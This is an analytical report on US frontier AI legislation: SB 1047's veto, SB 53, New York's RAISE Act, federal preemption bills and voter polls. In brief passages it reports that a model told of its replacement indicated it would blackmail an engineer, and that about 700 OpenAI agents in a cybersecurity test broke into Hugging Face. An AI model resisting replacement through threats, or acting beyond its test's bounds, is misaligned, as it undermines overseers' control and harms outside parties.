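Google, OpenAI and Meta spoke against the bill but said they favoured reasonable regulation. A partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a large venture capital firm, warned that it would set a precedent for other states. San Francisco's mayor, London Breed, opposed it, as did several of California's Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, whose House seat Wiener later ran for. According to Fortune (2024), the well-known researchers Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun called the bill's language vague and said it should regulate the uses of models instead of the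 models themselves, as France, Germany and Italy had argued in Brussels. Critics also said that developers would fear liability for whatever customers did to their models.

Fewer famous people supported the bill than opposed it. Elon Musk gave it a lukewarm endorsement. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, backed it partly because of its whistleblower protections. Landon Klein of the Future of Life Institute, another backer, cited polls that favoured safety rules and said investors had mobilised a network of AI companies and made the opposition look larger than it was.

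On 28 August the Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16, and the next day the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes by 30 to 9. Three months earlier, only one senator had voted against a version that included a new state agency, criminal penalties for false certificates, and fines even where no harm had occurred. The bill lost votes in the Senate even though its text had become milder, most likely because most of the opposition emerged between the two Senate votes. More legislators might have voted no without the August amendments, but there was no vote on that version to test this.

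### Why Newsom vetoed it

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to the bill's scope. He argued that because the bill covered models based on training cost and computing power, it would miss smaller ones that might be just as dangerous and give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of a large model, whether or not anyone was using the model in a risky setting. Newsom wanted a law based on evidence about how AI was developing. He agreed that the state shouldn't wait for a catastrophe, and noted that he had signed more than a dozen other AI bills in the previous 30 days.

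Governor Newsom did not name the audits, the shutdown duty, the customer checks or the whistleblower clause as reasons for vetoing SB 1047, so attributing the veto to any one of them is speculation.

Newsom's objection that SB 1047 would miss small, dangerous models does not fully explain his veto. SB 53, which he signed a year later, also selects models by computing power, and it puts its main duties only on companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so the objection applies even more strongly to that bill. He may have minded a crude threshold less when the duties attached to it were light. If so, his main objection to SB 1047 was its severity, and the phrase "stringent standards" in his veto message gives this reading some support.

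Senator Scott Wiener's office complained that the governor had faulted the bill for doing both too little and too much. The blogger thezvi, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, replied that the safeguards mostly required developers to have a safety policy, disclose it and follow it. That summary understates the bill's limits on releasing models and its shutdown requirement.

Others attribute the veto to economics. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the Chamber of Progress, predicted it because, he said, Newsom regarded the tech industry as a "crown jewel" of the state's economy. Newsom did write that California is home to 32 of the 50 leading AI companies. Kovacevich's correct prediction deserves some weight, even though he opposed the bill. But the same companies were still in California in 2025, when Newsom signed SB 53, so concern for the industry can't be the whole explanation. The outcome must also have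 depended on a difference between the two bills, either in what they required or in how hard the companies fought them.

Pressure from senior Democrats is another possible explanation, but it can't be tested from the public record. An override was always unlikely, because it takes two thirds of each house (27 senators and 54 Assembly members) and SB 1047 fell six votes short of that in the Assembly. California's legislature has not overridden a governor since around 1980.

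### SB 53 and what it lost

On the day he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom announced that experts would help the state develop safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed the bill, was one of the three leaders of the resulting working group.

In January 2025 Wiener introduced SB 53, which at first contained little more than the whistleblower protections and CalCompute. The Senate passed that version 37 to 0 in May. The working group's final report, published in June, recommended transparency about safety practices, incident reporting and independent evaluation. In July Wiener added safety plans, public reports on new models and incident reporting to the bill. He left out SB 1047's release bar, board, customer checks and duty to keep a means of shutdown.

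The Assembly's privacy committee then added audits to the bill, as it had done the year before. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) explains that outside auditors would check each year whether a developer had followed its own safety plan. The requirement would start in 2030 to give the young auditing industry time to grow. The committee also required developers to disclose whether they could shut a model down, but did not require them to have that ability. Members approved the bill 10 to 0.

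The audit requirement lasted less than two months. It was gone by the time of California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 11 September, in which the committee's staff counted 13 ways Wiener had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". The maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million per violation, and the revenue threshold for the main duties rose from $100 million to $500 million. The bill no longer gave whistleblower protection to contractors, including outside testers and auditors. The attorney general lost the power to update the bill's scope, and the Department of Technology would instead recommend changes to the legislature. Developers no longer had to publish their assessments of risks from models used internally, and would send confidential summaries to the state's emergency office instead.

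Incident reporting survived, but with a much smaller scope. The July version would have required developers to report any theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone who has them run it. The September version required a report only if someone died or was injured as a result of the theft. That change should count as a concession made for the clause. Other amendments strengthened the bill. The threshold for a catastrophe fell from more than 100 people killed or seriously injured to more than 50, and developers now had to comply with their own published plans or face a fine.

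Anthropic supported the bill. It preferred disclosure to the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047 and said that the bill would formalise what it and other frontier developers already did. It also argued that, without the bill, competition could lead companies to cut back their safety programmes. The committee's list of supporters and opponents included trade associations with Google and Meta among their members, but not OpenAI, Google or Meta themselves.

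These associations thanked Wiener for the amendments but still opposed the bill unless he made more. They called a $1 million fine excessive for what might be a paperwork error, though the maximum had been $10 million about ten days earlier. They asked for a 60-day period to correct violations and said that existing law already protected whistleblowers. They also objected that the bill exempted small developers of risky models. If Wiener had covered those developers, the startups that helped fight SB 1047 would very probably have opposed this bill too.

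The committee listed 56 supporters and nine opponents, including those who wanted further amendments. It warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions, since the latest amendments had only just appeared. The totals were close to those for SB 1047 in April 2024, before the campaign against that bill grew. The supporters included the Transparency Coalition, whose founders had called SB 1047 a lapdog.

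On 13 September the Senate gave SB 53 final approval by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*. The result was nearly the same as the 30 to 9 vote on SB 1047, although Wiener had dropped the most contested duties, cut the fines and no longer faced most of his earlier opponents. SB 53 went from no opponents in the Senate to eight over the summer, after gaining duties since its first floor vote. SB 1047 had lost support in much the same way despite being softened. The Senate's Republicans had voted for SB 53 in May, so the eight noes may be mostly a party vote.

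The difference was larger in the Assembly. California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) gives the result as 45 to 7, before the full roll call was available. FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* lists 59 votes in favour, probably because Assembly members can add their votes afterwards. That is 11 more than the 48 for SB 1047. Both bills passed both houses, and the outcomes differed because the governor vetoed SB 1047 and signed SB 53.

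### The RAISE Act

New York's bill came from Assemblymember Alex Bores, who later ran for Congress, and State Senator Andrew Gounardes. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 fell between the two California bills. It was mainly a transparency bill that required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, but it also barred them from releasing a frontier model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train such models. Before the vote, legislators had removed a requirement for outside audits.

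The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection compared New York's bill with SB 53 while Hochul was still deciding whether to sign it. New York's bill gave developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, and SB 53 gave them 15 days, or 24 hours if people were in imminent danger. New York's fines went up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. SB 1047's penalties of 10 and 30 percent of training cost would have come to the same amounts for a $100 million model, the least expensive it covered.

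Hochul signed the RAISE Act on the understanding that the legislature would pass agreed changes in the new year, as New York governors often do. The agreed version drops the bar on release, cuts the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, and replaces the spending threshold with California's revenue threshold of $500 million. It keeps the 72-hour deadline and adds an office for frontier AI within the state's Department of Financial Services.

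MultiState (2025) had pointed out that matching laws in two large states might be harder for the federal government to override. California's law, which Newsom had signed less than three months earlier, gave Hochul a ready-made text that some developers had already accepted. Any clause that went beyond it had to be justified separately, and the main ones that remained were the reporting deadline and the office. The office is a surprise, because Wiener had given up his Frontier Model Division over complaints about bureaucracy. New York may have made its office easier to accept by putting it inside a department that already supervises banks and insurers.

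The table sets the versions side by side.

| Provision | SB 1047, April 2024 | SB 1047 as vetoed | SB 53, July 2025 | SB 53 as signed | RAISE as passed | RAISE as agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties apply to | Models above 10²⁶ operations, or as capable | Same compute, and over $100m to train | Same compute, and revenue over $100m | Same compute, and revenue over $500m | Over $100m spent on training compute | Revenue over $500m |
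| Safety plan | Sent to regulator | Published | Published | Published | Published | Published |
| Release bar | Yes, and a bar on training | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Shutdown capability | Required unless certified safe | Required | Disclosure only | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Outside audits | As appropriate | Yearly from 2026 | Yearly from 2030 | None | None | None |
| Checks on compute customers | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
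| Incident reports | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if urgent | Same, for fewer incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| New regulator | Frontier Model Division | Nine-member board | None | None | None | Office in the finance department |
| Top fines | 10%, then 30%, of development cost | 10%, then 30%, of compute cost, after harm or imminent risk | $10m | $1m | $10m, then $30m | $1m, then $3m |
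| Public compute | Planned | Planned | Planned | Planned | None | None |

CalCompute appears in every version of the California bills, but it is weak evidence of what legislators will accept. Both SB 1047 and the July text of SB 53 made it depend on a later budget decision, so voting for it did not commit legislators to any spending.

### What else changed between 2024 and 2025

In 2024, SB 1047 reached Newsom with most of the industry against it. By 2025 he had commissioned a report, and Senator Scott Wiener's office promoted Wiener's new bill as carrying out its recommendations. A second veto would have meant rejecting advice that Newsom had asked for. Wiener benefited considerably from the governor's process without conceding anything in return, though he lost a year.

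There was also new evidence, which Newsom had asked for. The committee's analysis of SB 53 cites an experiment by Anthropic in which one of its models, told that it was about to be replaced, indicated that it would blackmail an engineer. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had signed the EU's code of practice, which is more demanding than SB 53, so a California transparency law would impose less extra burden than it would have a year before. Congress had still not passed a frontier law, and Newsom had written in his veto message that a California-only approach might be justified in that case.

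The drop in the number of opponents, from more than 150 to nine, is harder to classify. The milder text must explain much of it, since companies had less to fight. But SB 1047 was the first bill of its kind, and it attracted what MultiState calls a "massive amount of media and lobbying attention." A second bill was likely to be less of a novelty, whatever it contained.

Newsom decided on SB 1047 in 2024 and on SB 53 in 2025, so his decisions alone cannot separate the effect of each bill's text from the effect of the circumstances. New York offers the closest substitute for a 2025 decision on SB 1047, because its legislature sent Hochul a bill with a release bar and eight-figure fines that year. She did not veto it, but she agreed to sign only after both provisions were removed. The comparison is imperfect because Hochul is a different politician, lobbied by a different set of companies, and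 she could use California's new law as an alternative, which Newsom could not do in 2024. Still, two Democratic governors who said they wanted AI safety laws both ended up with no release bar and a top fine of $1 million for a first violation. This strongly suggests that a release bar and larger fines were politically difficult to accept, even in the more favorable conditions of 2025.

There is much less evidence about the rest of SB 1047. Nobody proposed customer checks or mandatory shutdown capability in the later bills, so no governor had to rule on them separately. These requirements may have been politically difficult, or Wiener may have dropped everything that could remind people of the old bill. Newsom's "kill switch" order of September 2026 needed no vote, so it doesn't show whether the legislature would pass a shutdown duty.

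California's evidence on audits, the clause advocates most want to know about, is slightly contradictory. The Assembly's privacy committee added audits in both 2024 and 2025 without a no vote, and the legislature passed SB 1047 with audits in it. But in 2025 Wiener removed them to meet the opposition's concerns, even though they weren't due to start for five years and the governor's own working group had stressed independent evaluation. The same set of amendments removed a dozen other things, and the associations stayed opposed, so there is no way to tell how much support dropping the audits won. Newsom never had to decide on a bill that had audits but no release bar, which is the kind of bill Illinois legislators passed a year later.

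## Congress and the demand to override state law

On 1 July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from the Republicans' budget bill. The House version would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws aimed at AI. According to Charlie Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), it would have replaced those laws with "essentially nothing".

The 99 votes to remove the moratorium exaggerate the opposition to it, so they are weaker evidence than they seem that blocking state rules without replacing them is far more unpopular than most safety rules. Senator Ted Cruz, who had drafted the Senate's version, voted to remove it. The budget bill passed later that day only because Vice President JD Vance broke a 50–50 tie. Its managers could not lose one more vote, so a few firm Republican objectors were enough to make keeping the moratorium too risky.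 After a compromise with one of them, Marsha Blackburn, collapsed, the other senators had little reason to vote for a clause that was going to fail.

Support for overriding state law survived the vote. By November Republicans were circulating new language, according to *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025), but they failed to get it into the annual defence bill. In December President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states' broadband funding. The order did not need a vote in Congress, but it could not repeal a state law. The Electronic Privacy Information Center argues that no president or agency can do so, and has contested every federal preemption move since then, according to *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (Broadband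 Breakfast, 2026).

### What the federal texts offer

Because an attempt to override state law without concessions had failed, supporters of an override began to discuss what they would offer in return. In autumn 2025 Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, proposed a federal version of California's SB 53 in exchange for preemption. In *A Preemption Deal Worth Making*, the policy writer Anton Leicht favoured a trade but thought safety advocates would want more, because they already had SB 53 and saw little risk of losing it. He suggested that the least they would accept was light pre-release testing or minimal rules for developers as companies.

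These proposals are the closest thing in AI policy to explicit terms for a trade. Each specifies the federal duties it would create and the state laws it would override in return. But the proposals come from legislators, writers and one developer, none of whom can commit the whole industry.

| Text | Backers and progress | Main duties | State law overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Obernolte, Trahan and two more members from each party; discussion draft | Safety plans, incident reports, licensed auditors, whistleblower protection | Laws "specifically regulating the development" of models, for three years |
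| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), July 2026 | The same six members; referred to two House committees | Safety plans, incident reports, audits, emergency orders to stop a model | State duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports, with no end date |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill (S. 2938) | A Republican and a Democrat; they sought a floor vote in September 2026 | Federal testing of advanced AI | None |
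| Thune–Klobuchar–Cruz talks | No text released by mid-September 2026 | Not public | Not public |
| Anthropic's draft, October 2026 | Circulated privately in Congress | Outside evaluation; a court could block a model | Some state laws; Anthropic promised to reword this part |

Obernolte, who had supported the moratorium, spent months looking for a Democrat to sign on to preemption. Bullock reports that Rep. Lori Trahan agreed partly because of the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model. Their June draft took much of its transparency section from SB 53 and added audits. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office, the auditors would need a licence from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that would get $100 million a year for three years.

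The U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) followed seven weeks later. It kept the June draft's provisions on catastrophic risk and dropped the rest, including long sections on education and the workforce. The Act sorts developers by size. Every developer of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report on each new model. Those with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must also publish a safety plan, follow it, and undergo a yearly audit. For developers with over $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, a licensed assessor must judge at least every six months whether their precautions are adequate. The June draft and the California law both start their main duties at $500 million in revenue, so a company with $100 million in revenue and $2 billion in AI spending would be exempt from those duties but would still need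 a safety plan and a yearly audit under the FRONTIER Act.

The fines reach $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation, so thirty days of non-compliance could cost $30 million. California caps its fines at $1 million per violation.

The largest addition would let the secretary of commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use on finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last up to 45 days, during which courts could hear only constitutional challenges to it. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed on a fresh finding. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison. This power goes further than the bar on release that New York's governor had removed from the RAISE Act. Two House Republicans besides Obernolte put their names to the proposal.

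The bill has had no vote, so it does not show that supporting a deployment bar now carries little political risk. The clause also benefits developers, because it would be the federal government's only means of restricting a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. On 12 June the government had used export controls against Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public. Bullock points out that officials had to improvise this with legal powers designed for other purposes, and that the company got no due process. Developers may prefer a written procedure with deadlines and a hearing.

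Politico published Anthropic's own draft bill on 16 October, and *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, 2026) reported its main terms. The government would have to convince a court of an imminent catastrophic risk before it could block a model, whereas the FRONTIER Act lets the secretary act first. Evaluators would not need a licence. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill in Congress, and Anthropic said the draft's wording on state laws was "not precise enough".

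In the Senate, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would impose safety duties without overriding state law. It would have the Energy Department test advanced AI for dangers such as loss of control. Majority Leader John Thune, the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and Cruz are building on a bill that Thune and Klobuchar got through committee in the previous Congress, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, was not part of their talks. She opposes overriding state law if the federal standard is too weak, which implies that she could accept an override if the standard were strong enough.

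### The dispute over the June draft

People who wanted stronger rules and people who wanted weaker ones both criticized the draft. NetChoice, a technology trade group, objected to its "aggressive auditing regime", and the Texas Republican Chip Roy called federal preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). The leaders of a teachers' union and a flight attendants' union gave the draft a "hard no". NetChoice's complaint is useful evidence on audits because the group objected even though the draft offered the industry the override it had long wanted.

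Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group ARI, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn a federal minimum standard into a limit on what states can require. ARI was already running ads against it in Trahan's home state. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's focus on catastrophic risk and loss of control, but said a national standard should be at least as protective as the state laws it overrides, Roll Call reported.

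Bullock made the most detailed case for refusing, though he called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed. Illinois's audit law gives no agency the power to write detailed rules, and developers pay their own auditors, so Bullock expected auditors to compete to cause developers the least trouble. CAISI could prevent that by licensing auditors, so he considered the federal duties worth having. But he objected to the phrase "specifically regulating the development".

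Courts have applied similar wording in other laws by looking at what a state law does in practice. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain meat because the ban worked as an order to slaughterhouses, which only federal law may regulate. By that logic, the draft would very likely have overridden Texas's ban on building AI systems to produce child sexual abuse material. It might also have overridden state rules on chatbots for children, if companies could comply only by changing how they train a model. Readers disagreed about the draft's reach. The Washington Examiner wrote that Illinois's audit law would survive, while a document from Trahan's office listed it among the laws to be "federalized".

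Bullock worried more about laws that states had not yet written. The freeze would have covered 2027 to 2029, when he expects the risks to grow and stricter state laws to become politically possible. States have also found it much easier than Congress to pass AI laws. A state law given up in 2026 might therefore be hard to replace, even after the freeze ended.

Leicht's essay *The Flood*, from July 2026, argues that the safety groups made two reasonable but damaging choices and misjudged the consequences. They expected better offers as public concern grew, and they relied on the broad alliance that had beaten the moratorium. Child safety groups and unions in that alliance would never give up state laws for narrow rules on frontier models, so the alliance could block a deal but not make one. The advertisements hardly mentioned the draft's safety provisions, and one ended with a candlelight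 vigil for dead children. Politicians who care about frontier safety, and might accept some preemption to get it, have now seen what happened to Trahan.

Leicht concedes that the draft would almost certainly have failed anyway, so by the formula P₀ − P₁ the groups' opposition did that bill almost no harm. Leicht's concern is that such opposition discourages potential sponsors of later bills, and nobody can count the sponsors who never come forward. However, the same six members who released the draft in June introduced the FRONTIER Act in July.

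Both sides agree that the federal duties were valuable, but they disagree about whether waiting brings a better offer. The FRONTIER Act is the first test of that. The override shrank to the three subjects that the bill itself regulates. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, it is aimed at the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois and closely related statutes. The bill also added an emergency power. But the override became permanent, and the bill dropped the draft's whistleblower protection and its $100 million a year for CAISI. One critic complained in a post titled *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*. The offer probably improved for the safety groups overall, because they had objected mostly to the breadth of the override.

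Bullock had predicted that an override limited to matters the federal law covers would win over, or at least neutralise, an overwhelming majority of the AI safety community. He was partly right. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had criticised the draft, later supported the bill, and Trahan credited the group's "rigorous, good-faith feedback" in a statement carried by Capitol Releases. Representative Scott Peters, one of the sponsors, said outside experts and advocates had also made the bill more targeted.

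ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* welcomed the revisions but still objected that the override had no end date and would take effect immediately, while the federal audit market would take years to build. The bill's deadlines support the objection about timing. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write rules for licensing assessors, and the largest developers would have up to a year after the first licence to hire one. So Illinois's audits could end about eighteen months before the federal assessments began.

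In August ARI published a counter-offer, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026). Developers that complied with federal law would satisfy any equivalent or weaker state requirement, but states could still pass stricter laws, and the proposal would expire after nine years. The plan would spare the industry duplicate paperwork but would not prevent another state bill like SB 1047, which is probably what the industry most wants to avoid.

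### After the July incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 agents joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act as news of the breakout was spreading, and one sponsor, Representative Erin Houchin, changed her argument. She had supported the June draft as a way to avoid "a patchwork of fifty different state laws" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). When the bill was introduced, she cited that week's breakout and said that innovation and guardrails "are not opposites" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight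 of Advanced AI*, 2026).

But the incident probably did not lead to the emergency power. Trahan's office had a summary describing the power by 21 July, two days before Houchin spoke of a breakout "just this week". The June dispute over Fable 5 is a more likely cause.

In September, several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI warned publicly that the companies' products could threaten human survival, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026) reported that some House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the recess until Congress had passed safeguards. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal cited "rogue AI agent swarms" in a letter demanding a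 vote on their bill, according to Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026). The House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, pointed to Trahan's work as an example of the party's work on AI, though its override of state law had made it unpopular with some Democrats.

The people who could stop a bill hardly changed their positions. Johnson said that companies could regulate themselves and slow down if they wished. Trump called the danger a "hoax". Senator John Barrasso, who counts votes for the Republican leadership, saw no proposal ready for a vote, and Republican senators did not discuss AI rules in depth at their policy lunch that week. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a record from before the midterm elections, lists the same six sponsors as in July and no action after the referral to committee. By these two measures, the July attack and the September warnings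 had not made the bill any easier to pass.

They may have done more for shutdown rules. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed requiring a "kill switch" and letting the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, wanted companies to control the switch and planned to ask the Senate to pass his proposal by unanimous consent. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Congress' AI safety window is closing* that he thought any broader AI bill would be "impossible" before the midterms and unlikely in the weeks after them. Kennedy apparently thought it would be much easier to pass a requirement that companies be able to stop a model than a requirement that they let outsiders inspect it, provided the government did not control the switch.

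The events of 2026 also count against part of Leicht's earlier argument. In autumn 2025 Leicht saw no obvious way for frontier safety to become a prominent public issue and expected jobs and child safety to crowd it out. By September 2026 members of both parties were arguing about rogue agents and human extinction. But Leicht also warned that attention alone does not produce law, and so far that has held. Of the AI bills in Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), only the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, which targets intimate images published without consent, had become law by August. As with the EU's ban on AI systems that make such images, the victims of the harm it addresses were easy to identify.

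### Amodei's plan and the position in December

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposes legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the laboratories, and let the government block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

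David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called this "regulatory capture", and some members of Congress also suspect Anthropic of wanting rules that hold back its competitors. Anthropic's October draft gives the charge some support, since it combined milder oversight than the FRONTIER Act with an override of state laws. The November plan gives it less support, because a company seeking only to burden its rivals would have little reason to ask that the government be able to stop its own training runs. A waiting period, however, might suit whichever company is ahead.

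The charge matters politically whether or not it is fair. Industry lobbying against a rule makes it politically harder to support, but a leading developer's support can make the rule look like a favour to that developer. Johnson used the September warnings differently, to argue that companies should restrain themselves without a law.

In early December 2026 Congress had still passed no law on frontier models. Every pending bill, including H.R. 9925, lapses when the new Congress meets in January, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, but most bills will still need 60 Senate votes, and Trump can veto whatever passes. Smith expects state laws to keep differing, although a federal standard has become possible. Cantwell would normally become chair of the Commerce Committee, one of the main routes for such a standard through the Senate. Her stated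 terms for overriding state law are strong federal rules with independent testing, so the industry will probably have to offer more in 2027 than it would have in June 2026.

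## Polls on specific measures

Republican leaders in Congress put off AI legislation in September 2026 even though most voters wanted the government to act. AP-NORC surveyed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September and found that 64 percent thought AI was developing too fast and 8 percent too slowly (*Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). About half said the same about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China.

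Broad support for AI rules doesn't settle the political cost of a particular rule, because legislators vote on specific clauses and general questions can hide large disagreements. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) reports a Gallup survey from spring 2025 in which 97 percent of adults agreed that AI safety and security should be subject to rules. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) cites that figure as evidence that the public thinks AI must be regulated. In the same survey, though, 54 percent wanted the government to write the rules and 53 percent wanted AI companies to write a shared set, with some people choosing both. The 97 percent can therefore include people who wanted only the companies to write the rules.

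### Support for named measures

Pollsters who recruit their panels at random, as AP-NORC does, have mostly asked how people feel about AI in general. Most of the questions about particular provisions come from advocacy groups, universities and commercial firms, many of which use online panels that people volunteer to join. Volunteers can differ from the public in ways that weighting doesn't correct, and a group that wants a rule to pass can word its questions to favor it.

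AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) reports an online survey of 1,007 likely voters, conducted on 10 and 11 June 2026. The institute campaigns for oversight of AI. Most of the survey's policy questions include an argument from each side. For example, voters read that supporters of pre-release testing expect it to prevent large-scale harm, and that opponents think it would slow innovation and give the government too much control.

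A week later, Verasight asked 1,690 adults about similar measures without giving them any arguments (*Americans want better AI safety guardrails*, 2026). For the Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the University of Maryland surveyed 1,202 adults between 30 July and 7 August 2025. Respondents read a briefing and the main arguments on each side, which experts from both camps had checked. The Maryland proposals concerned AI that makes decisions about loans, benefits or jobs, so the results are only indirect evidence of opinion on frontier models.

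| Measure | Poll | Arguments given | For–against (%) | Democrats / Republicans for (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish safety-test results | Verasight | None | 89–11 | – |
| Independent review before release | Verasight | None | 89–11 | – |
| Federal power to block a risky system | Verasight | None | 80–20 | – |
| Guaranteed "off switch" | AI Policy Institute | None | 86–6 | 88 / 83 |
| Safety tests before release | AI Policy Institute | Both sides | 71–13 | 72 / 72 |
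| Whistleblower protection | AI Policy Institute | Both sides | 69–14 | 68 / 70 |
| Formal safety review before release | AI Policy Institute | Both sides | 65–19 | 64 / 66 |
| Required, not voluntary, government review | AI Policy Institute | Choice of two | 65–22 | 70 / 62 |
| Government tests before use (decision-making AI) | Program for Public Consultation | Both sides, at length | 79–20 | 81 / 84 |
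| Government audits (decision-making AI) | Program for Public Consultation | Both sides, at length | 78 for | 78 / 82 |

The figures can be compared only between questions asked in the same format. Among the Verasight questions, letting the government block a system is 9 points less popular than making companies publish their tests. That is a small difference between a power to prohibit and a disclosure rule.

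None of these results concerns incident reporting, which negotiators in Brussels added to the AI Act with little trouble. Licensing comes up only indirectly. The Maryland proposal would in effect require a licence, because a system that failed its tests could not go into general use. The AI Policy Institute compared a formal government review to the one for new drugs, then asked voters to choose between that review and company self-testing. They chose the review by 68 to 20. Liability comes up mainly inside descriptions of whole bills, so how popular it is on its own is unknown.

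Support for these measures is similar in both parties. ARI found that 71 percent of Republican voters preferred mandatory testing and 17 percent preferred voluntary testing, according to The Hill's *Majority of Republicans support mandatory AI testing* (2026). The AI Policy Institute found lower support among Republicans on a similar question, 62 percent to 24 percent, probably in part because respondents could say they weren't sure.

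Democrats and Republicans differ more about AI in general than about specific measures. AP-NORC found that 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. The Annenberg Public Policy Center, which surveyed 1,330 people in February and March 2026, found that 77 percent of Democrats and 53 percent of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate it. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that 54 percent of Republicans and 34 percent of Democrats called US leadership in AI extremely or very important in June 2026. Yet Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) reports that a majority of 2,702 registered voters in April 2026 preferred stricter rules even if that meant possibly losing the lead to China. More Republicans took that side than opposed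 it.

Many people who want rules doubt that the government can apply them. In a survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026, 67 percent distrusted the government to regulate AI and 59 percent distrusted companies to develop it responsibly, according to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026). Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) shows that Democrats have become more sceptical than Republicans of the government's ability to regulate AI. That may explain why, in the AI Policy Institute survey, fewer Democrats (56 percent) than Republicans (65 percent) backed national security testing by government experts, a power that the Trump administration would hold.

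### Overriding state law, and stopping development

*The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute's report on its June survey, found that a ban on state AI laws was the least popular proposal tested. Sixteen percent of voters said states should not be allowed to regulate AI, 20 percent would let states set their own rules, and 50 percent would let states regulate until Congress passes a law. The institute combines the last two groups to conclude that 70 percent want states to keep some authority.

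If the 50 percent meant what they said, they would accept an override once federal rules exist, and they can be grouped with the 16 percent for a total of 66 percent. Voters seem to object less to an override itself than to one that leaves nothing in its place, as the 2025 moratorium would have done. Other polls fit this reading. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 52 percent wanted the federal government to take the lead over the states. Balara (2026) reports a Fox News poll from May in which 51 percent gave the federal government a great deal of responsibility for AI and 39 percent gave the states that much. None of these questions specified how strong the federal rules would be, which is what the dispute over the FRONTIER Act is about.

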